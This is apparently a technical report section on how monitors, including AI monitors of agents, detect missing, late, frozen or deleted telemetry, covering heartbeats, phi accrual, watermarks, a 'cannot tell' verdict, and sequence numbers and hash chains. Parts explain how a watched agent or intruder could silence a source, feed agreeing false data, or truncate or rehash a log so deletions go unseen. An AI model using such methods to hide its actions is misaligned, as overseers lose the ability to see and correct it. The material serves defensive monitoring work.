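Language models are poor at noticing what a text leaves out. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best average F1 score was 71 per cent, and no model exceeded 40 per cent on code changes. When the team instead added lines that were not in the original, the three models tested scored at least 86 per cent.

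Those models date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a study of clinical notes found the same imbalance a year later. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had AI judges compare notes with the transcript of the consultation. Each faulty note was paired with a correct version, so guessing would rank the pair correctly half the time. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing. A monitor reading a log with gaps has a harder task, because it has no complete original to compare the log with.

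AI agents that investigate security alerts have a related weakness in how they treat empty search results. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of company telemetry to test five agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each design received the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and could search the surrounding records before dismissing an alert or escalating it to a human analyst. The best design missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2 per cent.

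In ReAct, a common design, the agent chooses each search based on the previous result. It dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned something. Across all five designs, agents closed an alert without finding any records 1,148 times, and 211 of those closures (18.4 per cent) were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0 per cent of all alerts, so these dismissals were no more accurate than closing alerts at random.

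Tsegai and colleagues left all telemetry in place, and the agents missed the records because they searched in the wrong place. A search of a log that has stopped returns the same empty result, so an agent that treats an empty result as reassurance will make the same mistake during an outage.

Agents may also ignore data that did arrive. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) describes an agent that often failed to examine all the available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

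*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested newer models and found that partial records can be enough to show a failure but not to explain it. The researchers generated 312 traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent's run, and planted a fault in 216. With full traces, four of five models identified the faulty step in 85 to 97 per cent of cases and the fifth in 34 per cent. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to the fields that two common logging standards cover. The F1 score for detecting failures stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher, but no model found the faulty step in more than 0.5 per cent of cases. Nearly all the models' answers gave the visible symptom as the cause.

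The monitors could still detect failures because the shortened traces recorded that the run had failed. A harmful action that succeeds leaves no such error message, so these detection figures are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch an agent that misbehaves successfully. None of these experiments withheld transcripts from a monitor that watches agents for harmful actions, so the catch rates in the table above are calculated rather than measured.

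Misleading data also impairs AI monitors. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, added noise lowered the diagnosis success of every combination of agent and model. Shah and Kathrotia note that manipulated telemetry can also steer such agents. The risk is greater if the agent is allowed to act on its own diagnosis. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues found that evidence of safe operation is much less complete for agents that change systems than for those that only read data.

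### Telling the monitor what is missing

A monitor can account for missing data if its input shows which data are missing. *ARMOR* (2026), a diagnosis method for systems of many small services, uses a mask of three digits, one each for metrics, logs and traces. A digit is 1 if the signal arrived and 0 if it did not. The software still fills in missing data with zeros, but the mask lets the model distinguish a lost signal from a true reading of zero.

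A line of text can show a language model where data is missing. When Fu and colleagues marked each omission with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7 per cent on average. Adding placeholders takes almost no computation, but the collection system has to locate a gap before it can mark it.

A model also has to learn to work with incomplete input. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) describes training a detector on eight sensors while randomly switching each one off with 20 per cent probability. About five in six training windows then lack at least one sensor, so the detector cannot rely on any single one. This method requires retraining and prepares the model only for random loss. Engineers who expect sensors to fail during the event itself need to include that pattern in the training data.

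The people who read a verdict need the same information as a coverage figure. "No alarm, 14 of 20 agents reporting" is more useful than "no alarm". The register supplies the expected number of agents, and ordinary software can count those reporting. The figure should cover the sources that the particular alarm needs, since an average over all sources can stay high when a source the alarm needs is not reporting.

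A monitor can receive every record and still lack the fields it needs. Zhu and Pu removed only the field that recorded the agent's decision, leaving every event in the trace, and none of the five models located a single fault. Shah and Kathrotia report a similar problem with real agent logs that researchers replayed through a rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could not apply rules that depended on earlier events and could only flag risky types of action. A measure of coverage should therefore count required fields as well as records. For a monitor that runs its own searches, it should also show which sources the monitor examined.

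Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around the agent record what each summary kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript. Software can check identifiers such as file names by simple matching. Checking whether a paraphrase still contains a user's constraint takes an extra model call, which adds cost and gives an attacker another model to mislead.

### A third verdict: "cannot tell"

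A monitor that can output only "normal" or "alarm" has to choose one of them even when data is missing. A third output, "cannot tell", avoids this. Clear evidence of harm justifies an alarm however much data is missing. If the monitor finds no evidence of harm, it should return "normal" only if the sources that would have shown harm were complete, and "cannot tell" otherwise.

Tsegai and colleagues built much of this rule into an agent system called AIDA. Its ledger separates searches that found records, searches that ran and found nothing, and searches that failed. An empty result stays on the ledger as an open gap unless it supports a harmless explanation. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has investigated thoroughly enough. Otherwise, it can ask for another round of searches. After three rounds it must either dismiss or escalate the alert,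 so it can answer "cannot tell" only until then.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other designs, but about 95 per cent of those were real attacks. It cost about 11 US cents per alert, at the top of the range for the other designs. A version with one reasoning agent instead of three may provide much of the improvement at lower cost. It kept the ledger, processed less than a fifth as much text and scored 0.917 on F1, against 0.952 for the full version, but a sample of 300 alerts is too small to establish that difference. All these alerts came from one simulated attack scenario. On a second scenario, AIDA scored 0.927 and missed one attack after an incomplete search.

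Zhu and Pu tested whether models answer "insufficient evidence" when they should. They made pairs of traces with different causes but identical visible records, so the records could not determine which cause was right, and told the models to give that answer in such cases. They then repeated the test with an instruction to rule out the alternatives before answering. The table gives the results in per cent, including how often each model declined to answer when the evidence was sufficient.

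| Model | Unsupported answers, plain instruction | Unsupported answers, after ruling out alternatives | Needless "cannot tell", plain instruction | Needless "cannot tell", after ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 38.9 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

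These traces still contained plenty of detail. When only a few fields were left visible, no model gave an unsupported answer. The models answered too readily when a record looked complete but lacked the fact needed to answer.

Designers should therefore not leave the third verdict to the model's judgement. Ordinary software can block a "normal" verdict when coverage falls below a threshold. If an organisation needs an effective catch rate of 80 per cent from a monitor with *d* = 90 per cent, at least 0.8 / 0.9 = 89 per cent of harmful transcripts must arrive. Overall coverage of 89 per cent meets that requirement only if the loss is random. If an attacker or the watched agent could switch off a source, it is safer to require complete coverage from that source.

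The main drawback of returning "cannot tell" is extra work for operators. The three-source alarm described earlier lacks a source about 3 per cent of the time, so at one verdict a minute it would return about 43 "cannot tell" results a day. Grouping these by cause keeps the number of notices manageable, because one dead source then produces only one notice. Each notice also needs an agreed response, such as a switch to fallback monitoring, or staff will learn to ignore it.

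### Checking metrics, traces and logs against each other

Sometimes every source stays active despite a loss of data, and the loss shows only as a mismatch between sources. A web service that handles 10,000 requests should produce a predictable number of traces and log entries, so a defender can use one signal to check the others. The defender should compare the signals before any model merges them. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) warns that an anomaly visible in only one signal may be poorly represented after merging.

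Let *M* be the number of requests that the metrics report in an interval, *T* the number of traces received and *L* the number of log records received. If the system traces a share *s* of requests and writes *k* log records for each, the differences from expectation are

*r* = ( *T* − *sM*, *L* − *kM* )

A standard way to combine them is

*D*² = *r*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *r*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, which engineers estimate from a period when all three signals were complete. It gives more weight to a difference between signals that normally agree closely. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) applies the same kind of scaling to industrial control systems. If the differences follow a normal distribution, *D*² exceeds 13.8 by chance in one interval out of 1,000. A check every minute would then raise about 1.4 false alarms a day.

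Suppose *M* = 10,000, *s* = 10 per cent and *k* = 2, so the defender expects 1,000 traces and 20,000 log records. The differences between the expected and actual counts normally vary independently, with standard deviations of 40 and 500. If 990 traces and 14,000 log records arrive, *D*² is (10 / 40)² + (6,000 / 500)², or about 144, and logs are almost certainly missing. *s* and *k* change with new software and different kinds of traffic, so somebody has to keep updating them.

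A high value shows that the signals disagree, but not which one is wrong. It may also reflect a real fault that has stopped a service from writing logs. AEP's staff faced such a conflict in 2003 and dismissed their own correct reading. Unless other evidence explains the disagreement, the monitor should return "cannot tell" and name the conflicting signals.

A low *D*² is weaker evidence than it appears, because correlated sources can agree and still be wrong. If the program that collects all three signals stops on 30 per cent of the machines, the metrics might show 7,000 requests, with 700 traces and 14,000 log records. Those are exactly the trace and log counts expected for 7,000 requests, so *D*² is zero even though almost a third of the activity is missing from the data.

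False data can pass the check in the same way. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, observe that false readings may give an attacker more time than blanking the operators' screens, which clearly warns the operators. Agreement between signals is good evidence only if at least one of them travels by a path that the same fault or intruder could not have affected.

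## Noticing sources that fall silent or report late

A monitor can report "cannot tell" only after something detects that a source is missing. Ordinary software can do this with very little overhead by counting records and comparing clocks. The methods with the least overhead show only that a source has stopped, while those with more can find a few records missing from a stream that still looks busy.

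### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a source sends at fixed intervals only to show that it and the path still work. Software at the receiving end raises an alarm when *k* heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. Networks lose the occasional message, so setting *k* to 1 would cause constant false alarms. If *N* machines each send *b* heartbeats a day and the network loses each one independently with probability *p*, the expected number of false alarms a day is

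*N b pᵏ* (1 − *p*)

With 10,000 machines, one heartbeat a minute and 1 per cent loss, the formula gives these results:

| Misses before the alarm | Delay after the source stops | False alarms across all machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 2 minutes | About 1,400 a day |
| 3 | 2 to 3 minutes | About 14 a day |
| 4 | 3 to 4 minutes | About one a week |
| 5 | 4 to 5 minutes | About one in two years |

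Waiting for one more miss before raising an alarm delays the alarm by a minute and cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. If a record may arrive at most eight minutes late, as in the earlier example, there is time to wait for five misses.

The logging program should write the heartbeat into its own log, and the receiving software should count it after parsing, so that the heartbeat passes through the same stages as a real record. A heartbeat from another program on the same server can keep arriving after the logging program freezes. It would have done so in 2003, when FirstEnergy's alarm process was frozen but diagnostics listed it as running.

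When heartbeat alerts are based on logs, a slow log pipeline makes a healthy machine appear to be down. Microsoft warns of these collection delays and advises using metrics for availability alerts where possible. If an operator uses both kinds of heartbeat and only the metric one arrives, the machine is running and the log path has probably failed.

### Losses that come in groups

Real networks lose messages in bursts rather than independently. For *The φ Accrual Failure Detector* (2004), Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues sent heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second for a week. The network lost 0.4 per cent of the 5.8 million messages. If those losses had been independent, the chance of even one run of three or more would have been only about 30 per cent. Instead, they fell into 814 bursts, 48 of them longer than 25 heartbeats. The longest burst was 1,093 heartbeats,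 or almost two minutes.

Short bursts remove fewer heartbeats when heartbeats are sent less often. At one heartbeat a minute, the longest burst on that link would have removed at most two. But longer gaps occur. *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, 2026) describes heartbeats recorded between machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. One 24-hour recording contains a gap of 219.7 seconds from a machine that had not crashed. That gap would remove three or four one-minute heartbeats, enough to trigger an alarm set at three misses but not one set at five. An organisation should therefore choose *k* from the outages it measures on its own network and use the formula only as a best case.

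Telemetry loss can also affect many machines at once. Suppose 200 machines send their records through one collector, and the collector takes six minutes to restart. An alarm that fires after five missed records will fire for all 200 machines, although there is only one fault. If each machine is independently silent 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance that five or more of the 200 are silent at once is about 2 in a million. Five silent machines behind one collector therefore justify a single alarm that names the collector and lists the machines. This grouping requires a column for the collector in the register, and it also works for machines that share a network link or a software version.

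A grouped alarm can hide a machine that stopped reporting for a different reason. So when the collector recovers, any machine on the list that doesn't report again within a few minutes should trigger its own alarm.

A source can appear silent because of a fault in the machine monitoring it. *Lifeguard* (2017) addresses this for groups of machines that monitor each other. Each machine initially waits a long time before declaring another one dead, but shortens the wait as other machines independently report the same suspicion. By default, three such reports reduce the wait to its minimum. A machine with a poor connection receives few reports, so it keeps the long wait and wrongly declares fewer machines dead. With a central monitor, staff can follow a simpler rule and check the monitor's own connection first if most sources appear to go silent in the same minute.

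### Silence in ordinary records

Some sources cannot send heartbeats, for instance because another company runs them. Their normal flow of records then has to serve as the sign of life. If records arrive at random at an average rate λ, the probability of receiving none for a time *t* is

exp(−λ*t*)

At two records an hour, the probability falls to 1 in 1,000 after about 3.5 hours. That is the chance for one gap, though, and every record starts a new gap. A source therefore causes λ exp(−λ*t*) false alarms per unit of time, and busy sources cause far more of them than quiet ones at the same probability. To keep false alarms from one source down to a rate *A*, the waiting time should be

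*t* = ln(λ / *A*) / λ

| Average rate | Silence with a chance of 1 in 1,000 | False alarms from one source at that setting | Silence to wait for at one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 an hour | 8 seconds | 3 an hour | 20 seconds |
| 100 an hour | 4 minutes | 2 or 3 a day | 8 minutes |
| 2 an hour | 3.5 hours | One in three weeks | 5 hours |
| 1 a week | 7 weeks | One in 19 years | 4 weeks |

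Using the same probability threshold for every source would overwhelm staff with alarms from the busiest logs and leave the quietest ones unwatched for weeks. Allowing each source one false alarm a year treats them more evenly, but 10,000 sources would still produce about 27 false alarms a day.

Neither setting is fast enough to be useful for a source that sends one record a week, so sources that report rarely need heartbeats unless they run on a schedule. Better Programming's *Log Monitoring for Critical Log Streams*, an account by an engineer who managed security logs for years, mentions a weekly log stream that had produced nothing for two weeks. If its records came at random, about one gap in seven would last that long. If a job writes a record every Monday, staff can start investigating a missing one on Tuesday.

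Most rates change over the day. The formula still works if the software replaces λ*t* with the number of records it would normally have received during the silence, taken from the hourly ranges in the register. A working source has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending nothing when seven records are due. Suppose a source sends two records an hour by day and one every five hours between 18:00 and 08:00. If it stops at 18:00, only about three records are due by morning, and the number due reaches seven shortly after 10:00.

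The waiting time also needs correcting when records arrive in batches. A source that sends 100 records an hour in batches of ten has only ten independent arrivals an hour, so the chance that a working source stays silent falls to 1 in 1,000 after 41 minutes instead of four.

### Graded suspicion with phi accrual

A fixed timeout is either too short when the network slows down or too long when it recovers. The φ (phi) accrual failure detector replaces it with a suspicion level that rises as the silence lengthens. The software stores the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of Hayashibara and colleagues' tests, and calculates the mean and variance of the intervals between them. It then assumes that the intervals follow a normal distribution. If *T* is the time since the last heartbeat and *P*(*T*) is the probability that an ordinary interval is longer than *T*, the suspicion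 level is

φ = −log₁₀ *P*(*T*)

A φ of 1 means that one in ten ordinary intervals would last at least as long as the current silence. A φ of 2 means one in 100, and a φ of 3 means one in 1,000. If heartbeats arrive 60 seconds apart on average with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, φ reaches 1 after 66 seconds and 3 after 75. If the standard deviation grows to 20 seconds, φ takes 122 seconds to reach 3.

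The response to a silent source can escalate as φ rises. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a program that assigns jobs to other machines. At a low φ it stops sending new jobs to the silent machine, at a moderate φ it gives that machine's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high φ it removes the machine from its list. A monitoring team could similarly mark a source as late at a low φ, notify its owner at a moderate φ, and treat its alarms as disabled at a high φ.

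*The Computer System Trail* (2026), an overview of computer systems, describes a higher φ as a higher probability that the machine has failed. The ranking is correct, but a φ of 3 does not mean that failure is 99.9 per cent certain. The 10,000 machines in the heartbeat example produce 14.4 million intervals a day, so a threshold of 3 would cause about 14,400 false alarms a day. A threshold of 6 would reduce this to about 14, the same as the three-miss rule.

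Even that would not be enough in practice, because real intervals between heartbeats do not follow a normal distribution. On the link between Switzerland and Japan, false suspicions dropped as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, and dropped sharply again between 8 and 12, when single lost heartbeats stopped triggering them. If the intervals had been normally distributed, even one false suspicion during the week would have been unlikely at a threshold of 8. Engineers should therefore set the threshold by replaying their own recorded heartbeats.

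Adapting to the network can also delay the detection of a fault. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the documentation of a current product that uses the method, notes that the detector waits longer before suspecting a failure when the network is slow or unreliable. A source that slows down gradually because something is wrong with it gets the same extra time. The longest tolerable delay in the register should therefore be a fixed limit on the wait, whatever the value of φ.

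φ accrual is not always the best detector either. Wang and colleagues compared 13 designs and found none that was best everywhere. φ came first only in some of the tests with ten heartbeats a second, where it had to notice a crash within 100 or 200 milliseconds. With half a second allowed, the most frequent winner was 2W, which predicts the next heartbeat from a short and a long history and adds a fixed margin. It came first in 12 of 16 combinations of test conditions and accuracy measure.

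Wang and colleagues found that sending heartbeats ten times as often reduced false suspicions by 99 per cent when detection had to happen within 100 milliseconds, but gave no advantage at 500 milliseconds. The longest limit in these comparisons was two seconds. Log monitoring usually has minutes to detect a silent source, so counting missed heartbeats is often enough. Calculating φ is worth the extra work where delays vary a lot or where the organisation wants several levels of response.

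### Omission detection for AI agents

AI agents are hard for all these methods because an agent may write 50 records in one minute and then none for an hour while it waits for a person. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) first used a threshold on event counts to detect missing agent records. It detected only 71 per cent of omissions, because many harmless bursts and pauses look the same as missing records. A hidden Markov model, which uses the order of events, detected 92.3 per cent.

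A hidden Markov model assumes that the agent moves through phases that nobody observes directly, and that each phase tends to produce certain kinds of record. For an agent that handles orders, the phases are starting, validating, routing and confirming. The training software learns from normal traces how likely each move between phases is and which records each phase produces. It can then calculate how probable a new sequence of records *o*₁ … *o*ₙ is:

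*P*(*o*₁ … *o*ₙ) = Σ π(*s*₁) *e*(*o*₁ | *s*₁) ∏ *a*(*s*ₜ | *s*ₜ₋₁) *e*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

The sum covers every possible sequence of phases *s*₁ … *s*ₙ, and the product runs from *t* = 2 to *n*. π is the probability of starting in a phase, *a* is the probability of moving from one phase to the next, and *e* is the probability that a phase produces a given record. If the result falls below a threshold, the software reports an omission.

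As a simplified example, suppose each phase always produces its own kind of record. Each normal move between phases has a probability of 0.9, and a jump from validating straight to confirming has a probability of 0.001. A complete order has four records and scores 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the routing record is missing, the count drops only to three, but the score drops to about 0.0009.

Pathak and Jain tested the method on a five-agent prototype that processed orders for an online shop. They trained the model on 8,000 normal traces with about 40,000 events, collected over 12 hours, and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the training scores. They attribute the 7.7 per cent of omissions that the method missed mainly to retry and fallback sequences that were not in the training data. This is puzzling, because an unfamiliar sequence should get a low score and set off an alarm, and they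 do not explain why it would cause the model to miss an omission.

The paper does not report how many omissions the test contained or how often this detector raised false alarms. A threshold at the 5th percentile flags about 5 per cent of normal traces by design. At 8,000 traces in 12 hours, that would be about 33 an hour, so the 92.3 per cent may come with many false alarms. Pathak and Jain also did not test the method on a new system with little training data. A team that gives its agents a new model or new tools may also lack relevant training data, since the normal sequences are likely to change.

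The calculation is also poor at detecting records lost from the end of a trace. Adding a record to a sequence can never increase its probability, so a trace missing its last records scores at least as well as the complete one. If an agent sends nothing, the model has no trace to score. Designers therefore need to define a closing record that every normal trace must contain and set a timer for it, and they still need heartbeats for the agent.

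### Partial losses

A source can pass every test for silence and still lose the records that matter. Suppose the identity log of the invented company sends 3,000 records an hour, 12 of which concern changes of rights. If those 12 stop, the total falls by only 0.4 per cent, which won't trigger a volume alarm. The silence formula, applied to that record type alone, would detect the loss after about 35 minutes, since a gap that long has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring normally. Doing this for every record type would create many new false alarms, so it makes sense only for record types that an alarm depends on.

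Better Programming also describes logs that kept arriving after a format change but no longer triggered security alerts. In other cases, misread timestamps caused the alerts to filter out the logs, or long log lines were cut off. Operators can detect such faults by measuring the share of stored records that contain the fields the alerts use. If 99 per cent of login records normally include an account name and the share drops to 60 per cent, someone has probably changed the format. Checking stored records instead of the source catches faults introduced at any stage in between.

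Total log volume can also hide the loss of part of a fleet. If 30 of 1,000 similar machines stop logging, the volume falls by 3 per cent, which is less than most logs vary from hour to hour. A count of distinct machines drops from 1,000 to 970 and shows the loss immediately. A surge elsewhere can hide the loss even from a sensitive volume alarm. In one incident the engineer describes, a typo in an application sent debugging records to the security log and increased the incoming data tenfold.

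The same engineer's team once lost part of its logs because of a configuration error affecting two types of cloud account. The team could not tell how far the outage extended because it had no list of current or past machines to compare with the logs.

Counting the machines that report does not show whether each one sent all its records. To check that, each machine has to report how many records it produced, or number them so that gaps are visible. Better Programming considers such counts very advanced and prone to noise, so they are best kept for the sources that the most serious alarms depend on.

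### Records that arrive too late for the rule

A record's delay is the difference between its event time and its arrival time. Most searches select records by event time, so an alarm rule can permanently skip a late record.

A rule that runs every five minutes and examines the last ten minutes of event time can miss records that arrive late. If an event takes place at 10:00 and its record arrives at 10:25, the runs at 10:05 and 10:10 cover the time of the event but happen before the record arrives. The run at 10:25 covers only 10:15 to 10:25, and later runs cover later periods. An investigator can find the record in storage, but the rule will never examine it and will report no error.

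In general, if a rule runs at intervals of *I* and looks back over a time *L*, it always examines a record whose delay *D* is at most *L* − *I*. It never examines one that is delayed by more than *L*. In between, the chance is

(*L* − *D*) / *I*

The example rule therefore always examines records up to five minutes late, and has a 40 per cent chance of examining one that is eight minutes late. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and covers only the last five minutes. A two-minute delay causes that rule to miss 40 per cent of records.

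Microsoft's solution is to look back further in event time and accept only records that arrived since the last run. To handle delays of up to 25 minutes, a rule that runs every five minutes would search the last 30 minutes of event time for records that arrived in the last five. Each record then counts in exactly one run, so it cannot raise the same alarm twice. Microsoft also offers rules that run every minute and select records by arrival time instead of event time, with a delay of about two minutes.

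Selecting by arrival time does not work well for alarms that combine records. If one of two related records arrives on time and the other an hour later, no run receives both. Google's security product handles this by rerunning these rules over the same period. In an example from Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays*, two related events occur at 9:03 and 9:05, but the record of the first arrives only at 10:05. The first run misses the pair. A second run about four hours later finds it at around 14:00, about five hours after the events. Such a late detection may still help investigators, but it is too late for an alarm that has to stop something within minutes.

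A monitoring team needs to know its real delays before it sets any of these periods. Better Programming recommends measuring the age of the newest and oldest records in each batch, plus the average or 99th percentile age. The newest record matters most, because if it is old, the source is no longer keeping up. This check also catches a source that is working through a backlog. Silence alarms miss that problem because the source is still sending plenty of records, even though they may all be hours old.

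### Watermarks

Software that analyses a continuous stream uses a watermark, an estimate of how far the stream is complete, to decide when it has enough records to judge a period. *One SQL to Rule Them All* (2019) defines a watermark as a function from processing time (when the software handles a record) to event time (when the recorded event happened) that never decreases. If the watermark at 10:01 is 10:00, the software assumes that every record still to come has an event time after 10:00. The *Streaming Analytics* documentation for Apache Flink, a widely used stream-processing program, describes a record that breaks this assumption as late.

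A common way to set a watermark is to subtract a fixed allowance from the newest event time received so far. With an allowance of 20 seconds and a newest record from 10:00:50, the watermark is 10:00:30. Increasing the allowance catches more late records but delays every result. *Real-time Event Joining in Practice With Kafka and Flink* (2024) concludes that watermarks help only with slightly delayed events. A team can avoid some of the trade-off between completeness and delay by raising alarms from the first, incomplete result and correcting that result when late records arrive. It should also count the late records, because a sudden increase may be the first sign of trouble on the path.

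When several sources feed one analysis, the combined watermark is the lowest of the individual ones, so one silent source can hold up results for all of them. Apache Flink's *Generating Watermarks* describes a setting that marks a source as idle after a chosen time, one minute in its example, so that the watermark can move on. This keeps the other alarms running, but the software then treats the period being analysed as complete without the missing source. Whenever the software marks a source as idle, it should also notify the monitoring team, and alarms that need that source should return "cannot tell".

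Watermarks also limit how quickly a rule can detect that something did not happen, because the missing record may still arrive. Google Cloud therefore waits at least an hour before it evaluates rules that check for missing events. An organisation that needs to detect a silent source within minutes has to do so outside such a rule system.

### Clock errors

Comparing event time with arrival time works only if the clocks are right. A missing time zone is a frequent error. In an example from Google Cloud, an event occurs at 10:00 in New York (15:00 UTC) and its record arrives five minutes later. If the timestamp has no time zone, the software reads it as 10:00 UTC. The record then appears to be five hours late, and rules that combine several events examine it only in the later run.

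Clocks can also be ahead. In the Microsoft forum thread *Lookup data from the last == ingestion_time()*, JanAnders45 (2025) reported security records with event times later than their arrival times. No record can arrive before it exists, so a timestamp or a clock must be wrong. A single timestamp from the future can push a watermark forward and make correct records from other machines appear late. The software can prevent this by not advancing the watermark beyond the arrival time.

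The smallest delay in each hour helps distinguish a clock error from a slow network. Congestion usually affects some records more than others, so the average rises while the fastest records still arrive quickly. A clock error shifts every record from the machine by the same amount, including the fastest. If the shift is a whole number of hours, the time zone is the first thing to check.

### Frozen values

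Neither a heartbeat nor a count of readings would reveal a frozen source, which keeps sending the same old value, like FirstEnergy's strip charts in 2003. The simplest test looks for too many identical readings in a row. If a working sensor repeats its previous value with probability *r*, and repeats are independent, the chance of *n* repeats in a row is

*rⁿ*

Suppose a working voltage sensor sends a rounded reading every four seconds and repeats the last value half the time. An alarm that goes off after ten repeats in a row would detect a stuck sensor in 40 seconds but give about ten false alarms a day. Waiting for 20 repeats would take 80 seconds and reduce this to about one false alarm every three months. These figures assume that each repeat is independent of the previous ones. Real readings are less independent, particularly when the process is steady, so engineers should use past data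 to find how long runs of repeats normally last.

The repeat test does not work for values that should stay constant, such as the position of a breaker that nobody has moved for months. Those readings need a companion value that must change, such as a counter or the time the device took the measurement. A loop of old recorded values would also pass the repeat test. The loop may still be detectable, because a noisy signal almost never repeats a long sequence exactly, but detecting it would not show whether a fault or an attacker is responsible.

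### Baselines and exact checks

Teams disagree about whether to compare total log volume with a statistical baseline or to check every machine against a list. Users of Google's security product discussed this in the forum thread *Silent log source detection*, which began in 2024. One user, who manages servers that process payment cards, wrote in July 2025 that he had to prove that every server was logging and that he would be alerted if any stopped. Normal log volumes would not satisfy that requirement.

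If the daily volume from 1,000 similar machines has a standard deviation of 5 per cent and the alarm fires at three standard deviations, nearly 150 machines can stop without triggering it. A baseline that updates itself every week may also treat a lasting loss as normal. Like a register built from stored logs, the baseline overlooks machines that have never reported. The same user called such machines very common when staff set up systems in a non-standard way.

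His own solution updates a list from the company's asset database and compares it with the machines that sent logs in the last 24 hours. It sends any mismatch to the security system as a new record, which triggers an alarm. He described it as clunky. It also depends on the list being right. A machine that has stopped logging can go unreported for up to a day, and one that sends a single record in that time passes the check, even if it should have sent thousands.

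Baselines detect partial drops in log volume, as well as surges and sources that nobody listed, and they are also easier to set up. In a reply to *Silent Log Source Alerting* (EP0, 2026), another user described a dashboard that shows how far each log source is from its normal daily volume. He estimated that checking hourly counts would give a warning within about two hours.

Either method can fail if a team builds it from ordinary alarm rules. In December 2025, a user in the earlier thread reported that a silence rule based on Google's published examples also fired for healthy sources. A Google representative replied that this appeared to happen because the system reruns rules later and compares old records with the current time. The representative recommended using metrics instead.

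An exact check against a list of expected sources is better for any source that a serious alarm depends on, because a single silent machine may be the one that matters. Baselines work well as a second check on how much each source sends. For AI agents, the list should come from the scheduler that starts them, since an agent may run for ten minutes and never appear in a nightly inventory. Each run on that list should have an opening record and, once finished, a closing record.

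## Keeping records that reveal deletion

An opening and a closing record show that an agent's run reached the log, but not that every record in between is still there. Timers and counts check data only as it arrives, so they miss a record that someone deletes from storage a week later. Engineers therefore have to build the log so that a missing record can be detected.

### Sequence numbers

The simplest method is for each source to number its records consecutively. If records 1, 2, 4 and 5 arrive, record 3 is missing. Numbering can reveal one lost record among millions, even if the source sends records at irregular intervals. The missing record may only be late, so the alarm should go off only after the maximum tolerable delay listed in the register has passed.

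The source has to assign the sequence numbers itself. If the collector assigns them, a record lost on the way leaves no gap. A counter that goes back to 1 after a crash also hides any records lost in the crash, so the source should keep its counter on disk and continue from the old number.

Sequence numbers are good at revealing accidental loss but poor at revealing deliberate deletion. Someone who can edit the stored log can delete record 3 and renumber the rest. Deleting the last two records, 4 and 5, is even easier because it leaves no gap in the numbering. If the source is still running, its next record, number 6, will expose that deletion. If the source has nothing new to record, a heartbeat that carries its latest sequence number will also expose it.

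### Hash chains

Hash chains make renumbering harder. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. With a good function, any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous one:

*h*(*i*) = H( *h*(*i* − 1), record *i* )

The log stores every record with its hash. To check the log, a verifier recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

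Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy function. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds a number that stands for the record's content, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value *h*(0) is 1.

| *i* | Record | Content as a number | Calculation | *h*(*i*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent starts a task | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
| 2 | Agent reads a file | 45 | 7 × 19 + 45 = 178 | 78 |
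| 3 | Agent creates an administrator account | 83 | 7 × 78 + 83 = 629 | 29 |
| 4 | Agent sends an email | 27 | 7 × 29 + 27 = 230 | 30 |
| 5 | Agent ends the task | 60 | 7 × 30 + 60 = 270 | 70 |

Suppose someone removes the third record. The verifier goes from record 2, with hash 78, straight to record 4 and calculates 7 × 78 + 27 = 573, which gives 73. The stored hash is 30, so the chain breaks at that point.

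If someone removes the last two records instead, the remaining hashes are 19, 78 and 29. All three are correct, so the log looks the same as a complete log of three records. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain too.

A more thorough intruder can remove record 3 and recalculate the hashes after it, because the hash function uses no secret. Record 4 then gets the hash 73 and record 5 gets 71, and the four-record log passes the check.

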